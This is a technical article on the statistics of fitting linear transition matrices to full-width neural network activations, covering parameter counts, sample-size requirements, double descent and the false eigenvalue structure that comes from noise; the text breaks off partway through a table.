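# Parameter counts and overfitting when fitting linear dynamics to full-width neural network activations

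## What it means to fit linear dynamics to activations

Fitting linear dynamics to activations means finding a single matrix that approximates how a neural network's internal state changes from one step to the next. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations (the numbers its units compute), and looks for the matrix that most accurately maps each recorded state to the next. The method originated in fluid mechanics and climate science, where people use it to find growing, decaying and oscillating patterns in measurements. It appeals to interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, because a matrix is far easier to analyse than the network. But in many language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the state has 4,096 coordinates, so the matrix has about 16.8 million entries, often too many for the recorded data to determine.

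### Where the states come from

Fitting linear dynamics is most natural for a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector of d numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The number d is the width. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, write the update as hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, uₜ), where uₜ is the new input and F is the same function at every step. Such a network is literally a dynamical system, and replacing F with a matrix approximates the update rule it actually uses.

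A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no such loop within a single pass. It gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a vector of width d and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives the standard equations, in which Norm is a rescaling step:

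- z′ = z + Attn(Norm(z))
- z_next = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

The running sum z is the residual stream, and people usually call its value at one token and one layer the transformer's hidden state.

A trajectory is a sequence of these states, and a transition is a pair of consecutive states in it. For transformers, we have to choose what counts as a step, and the choice changes what the fitted matrix means.

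Linear dynamics can be fitted across tokens, by following the hidden state of the newest token at a fixed layer as the text grows. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls this a horizontal trajectory. Its equations show that the network's update acts on the hidden states of the whole context window, of which the newest token's vector is only one. A fit of the form hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ therefore has to treat much of what determines the next state as noise, including which word comes next. *DMDIntel* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) fits this equation to sentences in text-classification tasks, using the output of one layer's MLP before the network adds it to the residual stream.

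In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) record the final-layer state only at the end of each sentence of a model's written-out reasoning. They argue that token-to-token changes are mostly small and syntactic, while sentence-to-sentence changes are orders of magnitude larger and reflect meaning. Recording once per sentence yields far fewer transitions from the same text than recording at every token.

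Linear dynamics can be fitted across layers, following one token through the network during a single pass. Jaca and colleagues call this path a vertical trajectory and point out that the map is non-autonomous, meaning that it changes at every step because each layer has its own weights. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate matrix for each pair of layers. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) instead fits one matrix for the whole depth of language models, and *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) does the same for networks that process images. A single matrix is a compromise among the layers' different maps and may not match any of them.

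### The regression

In all of these cases, the current states form the columns of a matrix X, and the next states, in the same order, form the columns of Y. With n transitions, both matrices are d by n. When the data come from several runs, X omits the last state of every run and Y omits the first, so that the end of one run is never paired with the start of another (Dey, 2022, *Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Koopman Theory*). Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013) showed in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that the pairs themselves do not have to form a sequence.

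The transition matrix A is the d-by-d matrix that minimises the sum of squared entries of Y − AX. The solution is

A = YX⁺,

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a generalisation of the ordinary inverse to matrices that are not square or not invertible. If the rows of X are linearly independent, which requires n to be at least d, then X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ and the minimiser is unique. If not, many matrices achieve the same error, and the formula picks the minimum-norm solution, the one whose own squared entries have the smallest sum. The software returns a matrix in both cases, normally without comment.

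Each row of A is a separate regression that predicts one coordinate of the next state from all d coordinates of the current one, so a full-width fit consists of d regressions with d coefficients each. The pseudoinverse divides by the singular values of X, which measure how far the data spread along each of their principal directions. Where the data hardly vary, it divides by a number near zero, which amplifies any noise in Y.

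Most fits should include an intercept, a constant vector c, so that the prediction is Ax + c. One way is to append a row of ones to X and read c off as the extra column of the solution. The other is to subtract the average current state x̄ from X and the average next state ȳ from Y, fit A to what remains, and set c = ȳ − Ax̄. The two methods agree when there is enough data, but they can differ in an underdetermined fit, because the minimum-norm rule also shrinks c in the first method. If the intercept is left out and the states share a large constant component, A has to reproduce that component, which gives it an eigenvalue close to 1 that reflects the offset rather than any dynamics.

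### A two-dimensional example

Suppose d = 2 and the network passes through the states (0, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 1). That makes two transitions:

```
X = [ 0  2 ]      Y = [ 2  3 ]
    [ 4  2 ]          [ 2  1 ]
```

X is square and invertible, so without an intercept A = YX⁻¹, which works out to

```
A = [ 1   0.5 ]
    [ 0   0.5 ]
```

An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here (1, 0) has eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.5. The starting state is 4·(1, 0) − 4·(1, −1), so after k steps the fit predicts 4·(1, 0) − 4·(0.5)ᵏ·(1, −1). The first term stays constant and the second halves at each step, so the state approaches (4, 0). The forecast for the next state, at k = 3, is (3.5, 0.5).

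Now let the network actually move to (3.5, 1), a miss of 0.5 in one coordinate. With three transitions no matrix fits exactly, and least squares has real work to do:

```
XXᵀ = [ 13   7 ]    YXᵀ = [ 16.5  17.5 ]    A = [ 1      0.5   ]
      [  7  21 ]          [  5    11   ]        [ 0.125  0.482 ]
```

The eigenvalues are now 1.10 and 0.38. A researcher would report a direction that grows by 10% per step, or nearly sevenfold over twenty steps, where the earlier fit had one that stayed constant. The new matrix still accounts for 96% of the variance in the three states it was fitted to, so small prediction errors can accompany large errors in the eigenvalues.

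### What people read from the matrix

The eigenvalues of A describe how the state changes along each eigenvector. The component along an eigenvector decays if its eigenvalue has magnitude below 1 and grows if the magnitude is above 1. At 0.9, it halves about every six and a half steps. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation in a plane, so a pair with magnitude 0.9 and angle 45 degrees gives an oscillation that completes a cycle every eight steps and loses 10% of its amplitude per step. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes each eigenvector, or mode, as a pattern with a single behaviour over time, set by its eigenvalue, and the state as a weighted sum of these patterns. People also treat the rank of A, the number of independent directions in its output, as the dimensionality of the dynamics.

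Interpreting a fitted matrix's eigenvalues as growth rates assumes that applying the matrix repeatedly is meaningful. It may be in a recurrent network with steady input. But when the matrix is fitted across layers, an eigenvalue of 1.1 describes growth under repeated application of an averaged map, and the network never applies that map repeatedly.

The fitted matrix A also differs from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's own update at one state. As Kayal and Dashti explain, the Jacobian is accurate near that state and changes from input to input, while the regression finds the best single map over all the recorded transitions. A therefore depends partly on the inputs. When two coordinates always move together in the data, the Jacobian still shows which of them drives the next state, but the regression cannot separate their effects.

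Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) builds on this regression. It fits A by least squares, usually restricted to a low rank, and then computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A. Tu and colleagues define it as the eigendecomposition of YX⁺. Papers often present DMD as an approximation to the Koopman operator, an infinite-dimensional linear operator that describes how functions of the state evolve, even when the state itself evolves nonlinearly.

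A switching linear model has K transition matrices instead of one, each with its own offset and noise, and a hidden label that selects which applies at each step. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard version, in which the next label depends only on the current label, and extends it so that the next label can also depend on the continuous state. Switching captures nonlinear behaviour in pieces, but it requires K times as many matrix entries, or 67 million for four matrices at width 4,096.

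### R² and the identity baseline

The usual score for such a fit is R², the share of variance it predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the next states from their mean).

In-sample R² measures fit on the same transitions used to estimate A. For least squares with an intercept, it cannot be negative and adding coefficients cannot lower it, so it is nearly worthless as evidence when the model has many coefficients. Held-out R² measures fit on trajectories not used in any step of the fitting, including centring, projection and choosing the penalty, and it can be negative. The split has to be by trajectory because neighbouring transitions share a state (the next state in one is the current state in the other).

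Papers define R² differently. Kayal and Dashti divide by the squared length of the next state rather than its squared deviation from the mean, so a constant offset common to all states counts as explained. Yom Din and colleagues compute R² for each coordinate and average the results, which gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot.

These scores should be compared with an identity baseline, which predicts that nothing changes. This baseline is often very hard to beat across the layers of a transformer. Each block computes x + F(x), and *Deja Vu* (2023) found that in the OPT family of language models, x is much longer than F(x) and almost perpendicular to it outside the first layer. The cosine similarity between a block's input and output is therefore close to 1. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that individual coordinates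 in Llama 3.1 8B are also strongly correlated between successive layers, with correlations that are above 0.8 from the start and rise with depth.

A high R² on states can consequently sit alongside a poor prediction of the increment, the next state minus the current one. The algebra is short. Since Y − AX = (Y − X) − (A − I)X, where I is the identity matrix, predicting states with A and predicting increments with A − I leave exactly the same errors. Only the denominator differs, so

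1 − R²(states) = (1 − R²(increments)) × (variance of increments / variance of next states).

Suppose the increments have 2% of the variance of the states. A model that predicts the average increment for every input scores 0.98 on states, even though it captures nothing about what the layer does to a particular input. Explaining half the variance in the increments raises the score to only 0.99, and explaining all of it raises the score to 1.

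Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, report a linearity score of 0.99 between adjacent layers, which is equivalent to an in-sample R². The score drops markedly once they subtract the previous layer's state, and they give the small output of each block as part of the reason. Kayal and Dashti report an R² of about 0.99 for the interior layers of seven models. On five subjects they also ran the identity baseline, which predicts no change between layers. The average relative error over all layers for those five was 0.190 for the fitted matrix and 0.245 for the identity. Squaring these errors suggests that the matrix accounts for roughly 40% of the change from layer to layer, which is a real gain but much more modest than one would expect from an R² of 0.99.

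The baseline is weak in some settings. Yom Din and colleagues found that it fails between most pairs of layers in BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, while a fitted matrix does much better. The residual connection also doesn't carry states from one token or sentence to the next, so any similarity between those states comes from shared context and a shared mean. The baseline therefore has to be computed for each dataset, which takes one subtraction.

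### Why anyone would want the full width

Many researchers avoid the d-by-d problem by first projecting the states onto a few directions of large variance. Carson and Reisizadeh use 40 such directions in their switching model because they consider modelling thousands of dimensions impractical. Those 40 hold about half the variance of their trajectories, so the model's linear dynamics leave out the other half. A direction in which the states barely move can also be important, since a later layer can have large weights on it.

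A full-width fit does not discard any directions beforehand. Its modes are vectors in the network's own coordinates, so a researcher can compare them directly with the network's weights or with a direction known to encode some concept. Modes from a projected fit can also be mapped back to d coordinates, but the usual projected modes always lie in the subspace used for the projection.

These are good reasons, but a full-width fit has many coefficients to estimate. Each row of A has 4,096 unknowns at that width, and one token's passage through a 32-layer model supplies only 32 transitions.

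## How many transitions a full-width fit needs

### Counting the unknowns

The transition matrix has d² unknown entries, and each transition supplies d equations, one for each coordinate of the next state. A unique solution therefore requires at least d transitions with linearly independent current states, or d + 1 if the fit includes an intercept. At width 4,096, a fit with an intercept needs at least 4,097 transitions to determine all 16.8 million matrix entries. Passing 129 tokens through a 32-layer model supplies that many, but the unique solution at this minimum is usually a bad estimate.

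A switching model needs d² entries for each regime, meaning each value of its hidden label. Many also estimate a full noise covariance for each regime, which records how the prediction errors in different coordinates vary together and adds another d(d + 1)/2 numbers.

| Width d | Entries of A, d² | Noise covariance, d(d + 1)/2 | One regime, with offset | Four regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65,536 | 32,896 | 98,688 | 394,752 |
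| 2,048 | 4.2 million | 2.1 million | 6.3 million | 25.2 million |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8.4 million | 25.2 million | 100.7 million |
| 8,192 | 67.1 million | 33.6 million | 100.7 million | 402.7 million |

Carson and Reisizadeh chose four regimes using standard information criteria. Without their projection, a four-regime model at width 4,096 would have about 100 million parameters. Each regime needs the minimum number of transitions on its own, so a regime that covers 5% of the steps raises the total requirement 20-fold. Estimating the covariance raises it further. When a regime with n transitions is fitted with an intercept, the residuals span at most n − d − 1 directions, so the estimated covariance has no inverse unless n is at least 2d + 1.

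### Why n = d is far too few

Suppose each coordinate of the next state is a linear function of the current state plus noise of variance σ², where noise is whatever the best linear prediction misses. With d transitions and no intercept, least squares fits every data point exactly, including the noise. The error in a fitted row of A is the noise multiplied by X⁺, so its expected squared length is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the singular values s of X. When X is square and random, its smallest singular value tends to be close to zero, so the corresponding term can dominate the sum.

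Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact cost for independent Gaussian states, and credit Breiman and Freedman (1983) with the case where n exceeds d. On new data, the squared error per output coordinate exceeds σ² by an average of

σ²d / (n − d − 1).

The average is infinite when n is d − 1, d or d + 1. At n = 2d the excess is about σ², which doubles the error, and at n = 10d it is about σ²/9. To keep the excess below a fraction ε of the noise, n has to be about d(1 + 1/ε). At width 4,096 that means roughly 45,000 transitions for an excess of 10% and 414,000 for 1%.

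The covariance of the states does not appear in this formula. A direction in which the states barely move gets a very noisy coefficient, but that coefficient multiplies very small numbers, so the two effects cancel. Once n is large, every direction adds about σ²/n to the prediction error. In a full-width fit, each of the thousands of minor directions therefore adds as much error as a leading one.

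In-sample error moves the opposite way, averaging σ²(1 − d/n). If the best possible linear map explains half the variance, then at n = 2d the fitted matrix has an in-sample R² of about 0.75 and a held-out R² of about 0.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, work out when least squares beats a prediction of zero. With centred data, their condition amounts to n > d/R²*, where R²* is the R² of the best possible linear map. The condition also applies to increments, so if the best map would explain 10% of their variance, least squares needs more than 10d transitions to beat a forecast that adds the average increment to the current state. At width 4,096, the two tie at about 41,000 transitions.

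### Fewer transitions than dimensions

Below d, the pseudoinverse picks the minimum-norm solution. For independent states with equal variance in every direction, Hastie and colleagues show that the excess error per output approaches

r²(1 − n/d) + σ²n / (d − n),

as n and d grow in proportion, where r² is the squared length of the true row of A.

The first term is bias. A minimum-norm row lies in the span of the observed current states, which has only n dimensions. A random n-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the fit loses the rest of the true row. The second term is variance, which comes from the part of the noise that the fit has absorbed. It shrinks as n drops below d, because with more spare dimensions a shorter row can reproduce the same data, and a shorter row adds less error to predictions on new inputs.

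The table applies both formulas to a case where the predictable part has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, so the best linear map would score 0.8.

| n/d | n at width 4,096 | Excess error, in units of σ² | In-sample R² | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 410 | 3.7 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2,048 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 3,686 | 9.4 | 1.00 | −1.08 |
| 1.1 | 4,506 | 10.0 | 0.98 | −1.20 |
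| 2 | 8,192 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 20,480 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 40,960 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 81,920 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Going from 2,048 transitions to 3,686 makes the predictions much worse. A researcher who gets a held-out R² of 0.2 with 2,000 transitions and then collects more data could easily conclude that the dynamics are not linear. If the best map explains half the variance or less, the minimum-norm fit does worse than predicting the mean at every n below d.

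The rise and second fall in error is called double descent. People usually plot it against the number of parameters for a fixed dataset, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points out that earlier work found the same peak when the dimension stays fixed and n varies, as they do here.

The formula for n below d is less reliable for real activations because it assumes that the states vary equally in all directions. Hastie and colleagues also analyse data that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, with a true row in the same subspace. The minimum-norm fit does far better in that case, and its error can keep falling as the number of coordinates grows. So an underdetermined fit to activations can predict well if the states and the dynamics share a few strong directions. The peak near n = d is still worth checking for, but its height in a particular dataset is hard to predict.

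### Double descent in fitted dynamics

The theory above covers ordinary regression. In *Beyond Occam's Razor in System Identification*, Ribeiro, Hendriks and colleagues (2021) tested whether the peak also appears in data from dynamical systems, using a simulated nonlinear system with one input and one output. They predicted the next output from the last two inputs and last two outputs, after passing those four numbers through m random cosine functions, and fitted the m weights by minimum-norm least squares. They trained on 400 time steps and varied m from 40 to 400,000, with ten repeats at each setting.

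The one-step error on test data followed the usual U-shape, then peaked at m = 400 and fell again. The norm of the weight vector also peaked at m = 400. The error also showed a second descent when the model ran freely, with each prediction fed back in as the next input. At m = 400 the largest singular value of the data matrix was over a million times the smallest, so even rounding errors grew as the simulation ran. Adding a ridge penalty flattened the peak, and the peak sharpened as the penalty shrank.

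They found the same shape in measurements from two electric motors driving a pulley, although for the larger models on this data they averaged 2,000 different solutions instead of taking the minimum-norm one. All their models have a single output, but the rows of a transition matrix share the same X, so every row reaches the peak at the same point.

*Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (2024) varied the amount of data instead, for a system with five hidden states. The larger models showed double descent. The smaller ones did not, which the paper attributes to the experiments starting at 100 samples and adding 50 at a time. A learning curve sampled this coarsely can miss the peak. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, report results for reconstructing sea surface temperatures from a few sensors and for stepping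 a reduced model of a differential equation forward in time. They trace the peak to extreme amplification of one unwanted signal, much like the amplification caused by the small singular value above.

### Transitions from a single trajectory

Transitions from one trajectory are not independent, but fitting a linear system takes far fewer of them than the traditional correction implies. That correction counts only one independent sample per mixing time, which is the number of steps until the state barely depends on where the trajectory started.

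Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, study a system that follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is fresh Gaussian noise at every step, equally strong in all directions. They fit A by least squares to one trajectory. For a stable system (all eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude) and a long enough trajectory, the error in A is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

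√( d log(d/δ) / (n λ_min) ).

The error here is the largest over all unit-length input directions. The quantity λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian, I + AAᵀ + A²(A²)ᵀ + …, which measures how much noise builds up in the state along each direction. A system with a long memory accumulates more noise, so its states are larger relative to the fresh noise at each step, which makes A easier to estimate.

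In one dimension, the estimate of a single coefficient a has a standard error of about √((1 − a²)/n), a classical result quoted in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022). With 1,000 steps, that is 0.032 for a = 0, where the states are independent, and 0.0045 for a = 0.99. The second estimate is seven times as accurate, even though neighbouring states have a correlation of 0.99. Correlations in that process take on the order of 100 steps to fade, so counting one sample per 100 steps would leave only ten. The advantage disappears for one-step prediction, because the smaller error in a multiplies larger states, and the excess squared error is about σ²/n in both cases.

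Correlated states don't make the estimate worse here, because the noise at each step is independent of everything before it. The error in the estimate comes from the sum, over all steps, of each step's noise times its state. These products are uncorrelated across steps, however similar the states are, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, as it would be for independent data.

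In *Finite-time Identification of Stable Linear Systems*, Jedra and Proutiere (2020) removed the extra logarithm. Their error bound falls as √((d + log(1/δ))/n), the best possible rate, once the trajectory passes a minimum length that does depend on the system's memory. If A is a rotation multiplied by ρ, that minimum grows about tenfold as ρ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. By this rate, learning the matrix takes more data than predicting with it. Reducing the error in the worst direction to 0.1 takes on the order of 100d transitions when the states vary no more than the noise in that direction, compared with 11d for a 10% excess in prediction error.

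These bounds are useful for seeing how the requirement grows with d, but not for choosing n. Tsiamis and colleagues warn that their constants are typically much larger than those from classical large-sample theory. The formulas for independent data also become less accurate when n is only a few times d. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, found that even fairly mild correlation between samples made these formulas mispredict held-out error in ridge regression.

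*Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems* (Sarkar and Rakhlin, 2018) extends the analysis to systems that grow. The error falls roughly as 1/√n for stable systems, roughly as 1/n when all eigenvalues are very close to 1 in magnitude, and exponentially when they all exceed 1 in magnitude. But if a growing eigenvalue has more than one independent eigenvector, least squares may never converge to the right matrix, however long the trajectory and however large the states compared with the noise. For example, when A = 1.1·I in two dimensions, the trajectory grows along a single line set by the early noise and provides almost no information about the perpendicular direction. Several runs would follow different lines and so cover the plane.

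Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, compare many short trajectories with a few long ones. With m independent trajectories of T steps, and m at least about as large as d, the worst-case error falls as d/(mT), the same rate as for mT independent samples. With fewer trajectories, the error can be larger by a factor of d/m. At width 4,096, 4,096 runs of 100 steps and 410 runs of 1,000 steps both give about 410,000 transitions, but the worst-case error can be up to about ten times larger with the 410 longer runs. This difference applies when error is measured over whole trajectories as long as those in the training data, and it mostly disappears when error is measured over a short, fixed number of steps.

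### When correlation does reduce the effective sample size

The reassuring results depend on unpredictable noise, which a linear fit to activations rarely has. The residual contains whatever the matrix cannot represent, such as nonlinearity. In fits across tokens, it also contains the effects of everything in the context beyond the newest token's state. A passage of legal text can continue for hundreds of tokens, so its influence on the residual persists from one token to the next. Fits across layers have a similar problem because each layer's map differs from the single fitted map in the same way on every pass.

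Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020) show in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* that the best achievable worst-case excess error is about σ²d/n with independent noise. When the noise can depend on the state, it is about τσ²d/n, where τ is the mixing time, so n transitions reduce the error only as much as n/τ would with independent noise. A slow process spends a long time in one region, where a nonlinear relationship looks like one particular line, and the data from that region don't show that the best line overall is different. With state-dependent noise, keeping only one sample in every τ is about as good as any method can do in the worst case.

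That is a worst case. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*, show how dependence affects the error of least squares on a particular dataset. The σ² in the usual formula becomes the long-run variance of the products of residual and state, which includes the correlations between different steps. If these products are uncorrelated across steps, dependence only increases the minimum sample length. Their condition for that minimum requires the number of nearly independent blocks of data, rather than the number of transitions, to exceed a multiple of d.

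If the correlation between products decays geometrically, with a correlation of c between consecutive products, the variance grows by a factor of roughly (1 + c)/(1 − c). Suppose the residuals and the states each have a correlation of 0.9 from one token to the next, and vary independently of each other. Then c = 0.81 and the factor is about 9.5, so 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 10,500 independent ones. The factor is much smaller for directions that fluctuate quickly, because their products have a smaller c.

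In most language models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so continuations of the same prompt have identical states over that prompt. Sampling 100 continuations of a 200-token prompt produces 20,000 prompt states, of which only 200 are distinct. The other 19,800 are copies that add no new information and should be dropped.

The continuations also resemble one another. If the products from different runs on the same prompt have an average correlation of 0.1, then 100 runs are equivalent to 100/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about nine, independent ones. Fifty prompts with 100 runs each would then give the equivalent of about 460 independent trajectories instead of 5,000. Runs that share a prompt belong together in either the training set or the held-out set, since otherwise the held-out data resemble the training data and the score is too high.

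### Directions the data never excite

A very large dataset can still leave most of A undetermined if the states span only a few dimensions. Consider a recurrent network of width 256, trained on a simple task, whose states stay within a ten-dimensional subspace. Recording 1,000 runs of 100 transitions each gives 100,000 transitions, or about 390 for each of the 256 dimensions, which looks ample by count alone.

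But X has rank 10, so the data determine what A does in only ten directions, which accounts for 10 × 256 = 2,560 numbers. The other 246 directions never occur, so 62,976 of the 65,536 unknowns (96%) are free, and more runs of the same task would not constrain them. The pseudoinverse sets them all to zero.

The problem does not show up in held-out R². In the decomposition used by Hastie and colleagues, the bias is the part of the true coefficients in directions the training data do not span, weighted by how much new states vary in those directions. New runs of the same task do not vary in them, so the bias is zero. Hastie and colleagues also note that directions with vanishing variance can be left out of the dimension count. With ten dimensions and 100,000 independent transitions, the excess prediction error would be about 0.01% of the noise.

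The fitted matrix becomes misleading when someone interprets it or uses it outside the data. If a researcher pushes the state out of the ten-dimensional subspace, the matrix predicts that the push vanishes in a single step, but the network might amplify it. The 246 zero eigenvalues of A also look like very fast decay, though they result entirely from the minimum-norm rule.

In real states, the minor directions usually have a tiny variance rather than none, so X technically has full rank and the software raises no warning. The standard error of a coefficient along a direction with variance v is about σ/√(nv), with n corrected for correlation. If the ten main directions have a variance of 1, the others have a variance of one millionth and σ is 0.1, then with 100,000 transitions the standard error is 0.0003 in a main direction and 0.32 in a minor one. A coefficient of 0.3 in a minor direction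 would be indistinguishable from noise.

Jedra and Proutiere (2019), in *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification*, prove that the least-excited direction sets a minimum sample size for any estimator that must also work on systems close to the true one. Theorists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that noise directly drives every direction of the state, as Tsiamis and colleagues do to simplify their exposition. That assumption is not guaranteed to hold for a trained network, because its states vary only as much as its inputs and weights make them.

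Control engineers deal with weak directions by choosing inputs that excite them. The equivalent for a network is to add small random vectors to the hidden state and record the state that follows. This determines the missing entries, but it measures how the network responds to states it would not normally reach, so its usefulness depends on the purpose of the fit.

### Drawing up a sample budget

Anyone planning a full-width fit has to decide first whether the matrix is for prediction or interpretation, because the two need very different amounts of data. A small pilot sample can supply the other quantities needed to estimate the number of transitions.

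1. **Fix the target.** For one-step prediction with an excess error of at most ε times the noise, the fit needs about d(1 + 1/ε) effective transitions. To beat the average increment, it needs more than d divided by the R² that a perfect linear map would reach on increments. For reading individual directions, the requirement is σ²/(v × s²), where v is the variance of the weakest direction of interest and s is the standard error that would be acceptable.
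2. **Remove duplicates.** Keep one copy of the states over each shared prompt, and write down the number of distinct prompts next to the number of transitions.
3. **Correct for correlation.** Fit the pilot data after projecting them to a few dozen dimensions, multiply the residuals by the states, and measure how strongly these products correlate from step to step and between runs on the same prompt. Multiply the requirement from step 1 by the resulting factors.
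4. **Check the spread of the states.** Compute the variance of the pilot states along each principal direction. Directions with almost no variance will stay undetermined at any affordable n, so either leave them out of the interpretation or excite them deliberately.
5. **Allow for regimes.** Divide the requirement by the share of steps that the rarest regime covers.
6. **Confirm with a learning curve.** Fit on half the trajectories and then on all of them, with the same held-out set. In theory, doubling the data from 2d to 4d effective transitions cuts held-out error by a third, while doubling from 10d to 20d cuts it by about 5%. An error that rises with more data suggests that n is still below d.

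For width 4,096 and an excess of 10%, step 1 gives about 45,000 effective transitions. With the correlation factor of 9.5 from the earlier example, that becomes about 430,000 tokens, or 860 texts of 500 tokens each. If the aim is to forecast whole passages, the result from Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi suggests spreading the same tokens over about 4,000 shorter texts. A switching model whose rarest regime covers 10% of the steps would need 4.3 million tokens.

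Collecting enough transitions is fairly easy at the token level. Anyone can run an open-weights model over as much text as they like without storing the states, because least squares uses only the sums XXᵀ and YXᵀ (plus the two means for an intercept). Each sum takes about 134 megabytes in double precision at this width, however many tokens go in. A token-level fit with n below 10d is therefore hard to justify when the model has open weights and ordinary text will do.

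Sentence-level data are much scarcer. Carson and Reisizadeh's corpus has about four transitions per trajectory, so 45,000 transitions would require more than 11,000 trajectories at that rate, even if every transition counted as an independent sample. The main obstacle is the limited number of benchmark questions rather than generating more text, because repeated runs on the same question are correlated.

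Data on a single topic or a rare behaviour can be even harder to extend, since someone has to find or provoke each example. Suppose a researcher has 300 transcripts of some unusual behaviour, with 20 sentence transitions in each, and treats all 6,000 transitions as independent. At width 4,096, the excess error is 2.15σ², and the fit predicts better than the mean only if a perfect linear map would explain more than 68% of the variance. With the same 6,000 transitions, a fit in about 545 dimensions would have an excess error of 0.10σ².

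## What an underdetermined fit produces from pure noise

Most people fit a transition matrix to interpret it, so false structure in the matrix matters as much as poor predictions. The clearest way to measure how much structure the method itself creates is to fit data with no dynamics. Suppose every coordinate of every state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The current state then carries no information about the next one, so the correct transition matrix is zero and any nonzero entry in the fitted matrix is false structure.

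### A high R² from nothing

When n is at most d, the fit reproduces even pure noise exactly, so the in-sample R² is 1. Hastie and colleagues call such an estimator an interpolator.

When n exceeds d, the training R² drops to about d/n. One coordinate of the next state, recorded over all n transitions, is a list of n random numbers. Least squares projects that list onto the d-dimensional space spanned by the coordinates of the current state, which on average preserves a fraction d/n of a random vector's squared length. With d = 2,048 and n = 3,600, the training R² on pure noise is about 0.57, and the held-out R² from the formula in the previous section is −1.3.

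Averaged over 2,048 coordinates, the in-sample R² also varies by less than 0.001 from one noise dataset to another. A researcher who gets 0.57 on two different sets of prompts has therefore not necessarily replicated a finding, because fits to pure noise agree just as closely. An in-sample R² should be compared with d/n instead of zero.

### False rank

The minimum-norm rule again creates zero eigenvalues that look like very fast decay, as it did for the recurrent network whose states stayed within ten dimensions, but here the number of transitions sets the rank. At width 4,096 with 200 noise transitions, the fitted matrix has rank 200 and 3,896 eigenvalues that are exactly zero. Someone who takes the rank as the dimensionality of the dynamics would conclude that the network computes in 200 of its 4,096 dimensions.

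Dawson, Hemati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* that dynamic mode decomposition by default returns as many modes as there are pairs of states, a number that is arbitrary with respect to the system. An easy check is to fit half the data. If the rank also halves, the rank reflects the sample size.

### The disc of noise eigenvalues

The nonzero eigenvalues follow a simple law when the transitions are separate pairs that share no states. For n below d, the nonzero eigenvalues of YX⁺ are those of the smaller n-by-n matrix X⁺Y, since two matrices multiplied in either order have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Here X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Because Y is independent of X, the product XᵀY has the same distribution as (XᵀX)^½G, where G is an n-by-n matrix of fresh normal draws. So X⁺Y behaves like

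(XᵀX)^(−½) G.

This matrix has no preferred orientation, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix fill a disc around zero in the complex plane. The squared radius of the disc is the average squared singular value, which here is the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹, or about n/(d − n). Above d, the same argument applies to G(XXᵀ)^(−½) and gives d/(n − d). The radius is therefore

- √(n/(d − n)) for n below d
- √(d/(n − d)) for n above d.

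*Progress on the study of the Ginibre ensembles I* (2022), a survey of random matrices, gives this radius and the density of eigenvalues inside the disc for complex Gaussian data. Real data should behave the same way at large sizes. *A geometrical triumvirate of real random matrices* (2012) reports that when n = d, the distribution for real matrices matches the complex one at large sizes.

Integrating the density gives the number of eigenvalues outside the unit circle, which a researcher would interpret as growing modes. That number is about n − d/2 for n between d/2 and d, and about d − n/2 for n between d and 2d. The table shows this number for width 4,096.

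| Noise transitions n | In-sample R² | Zero eigenvalues | Disc radius | Growing modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 1.00 | 3,686 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 2,048 | 1.00 | about 0 |
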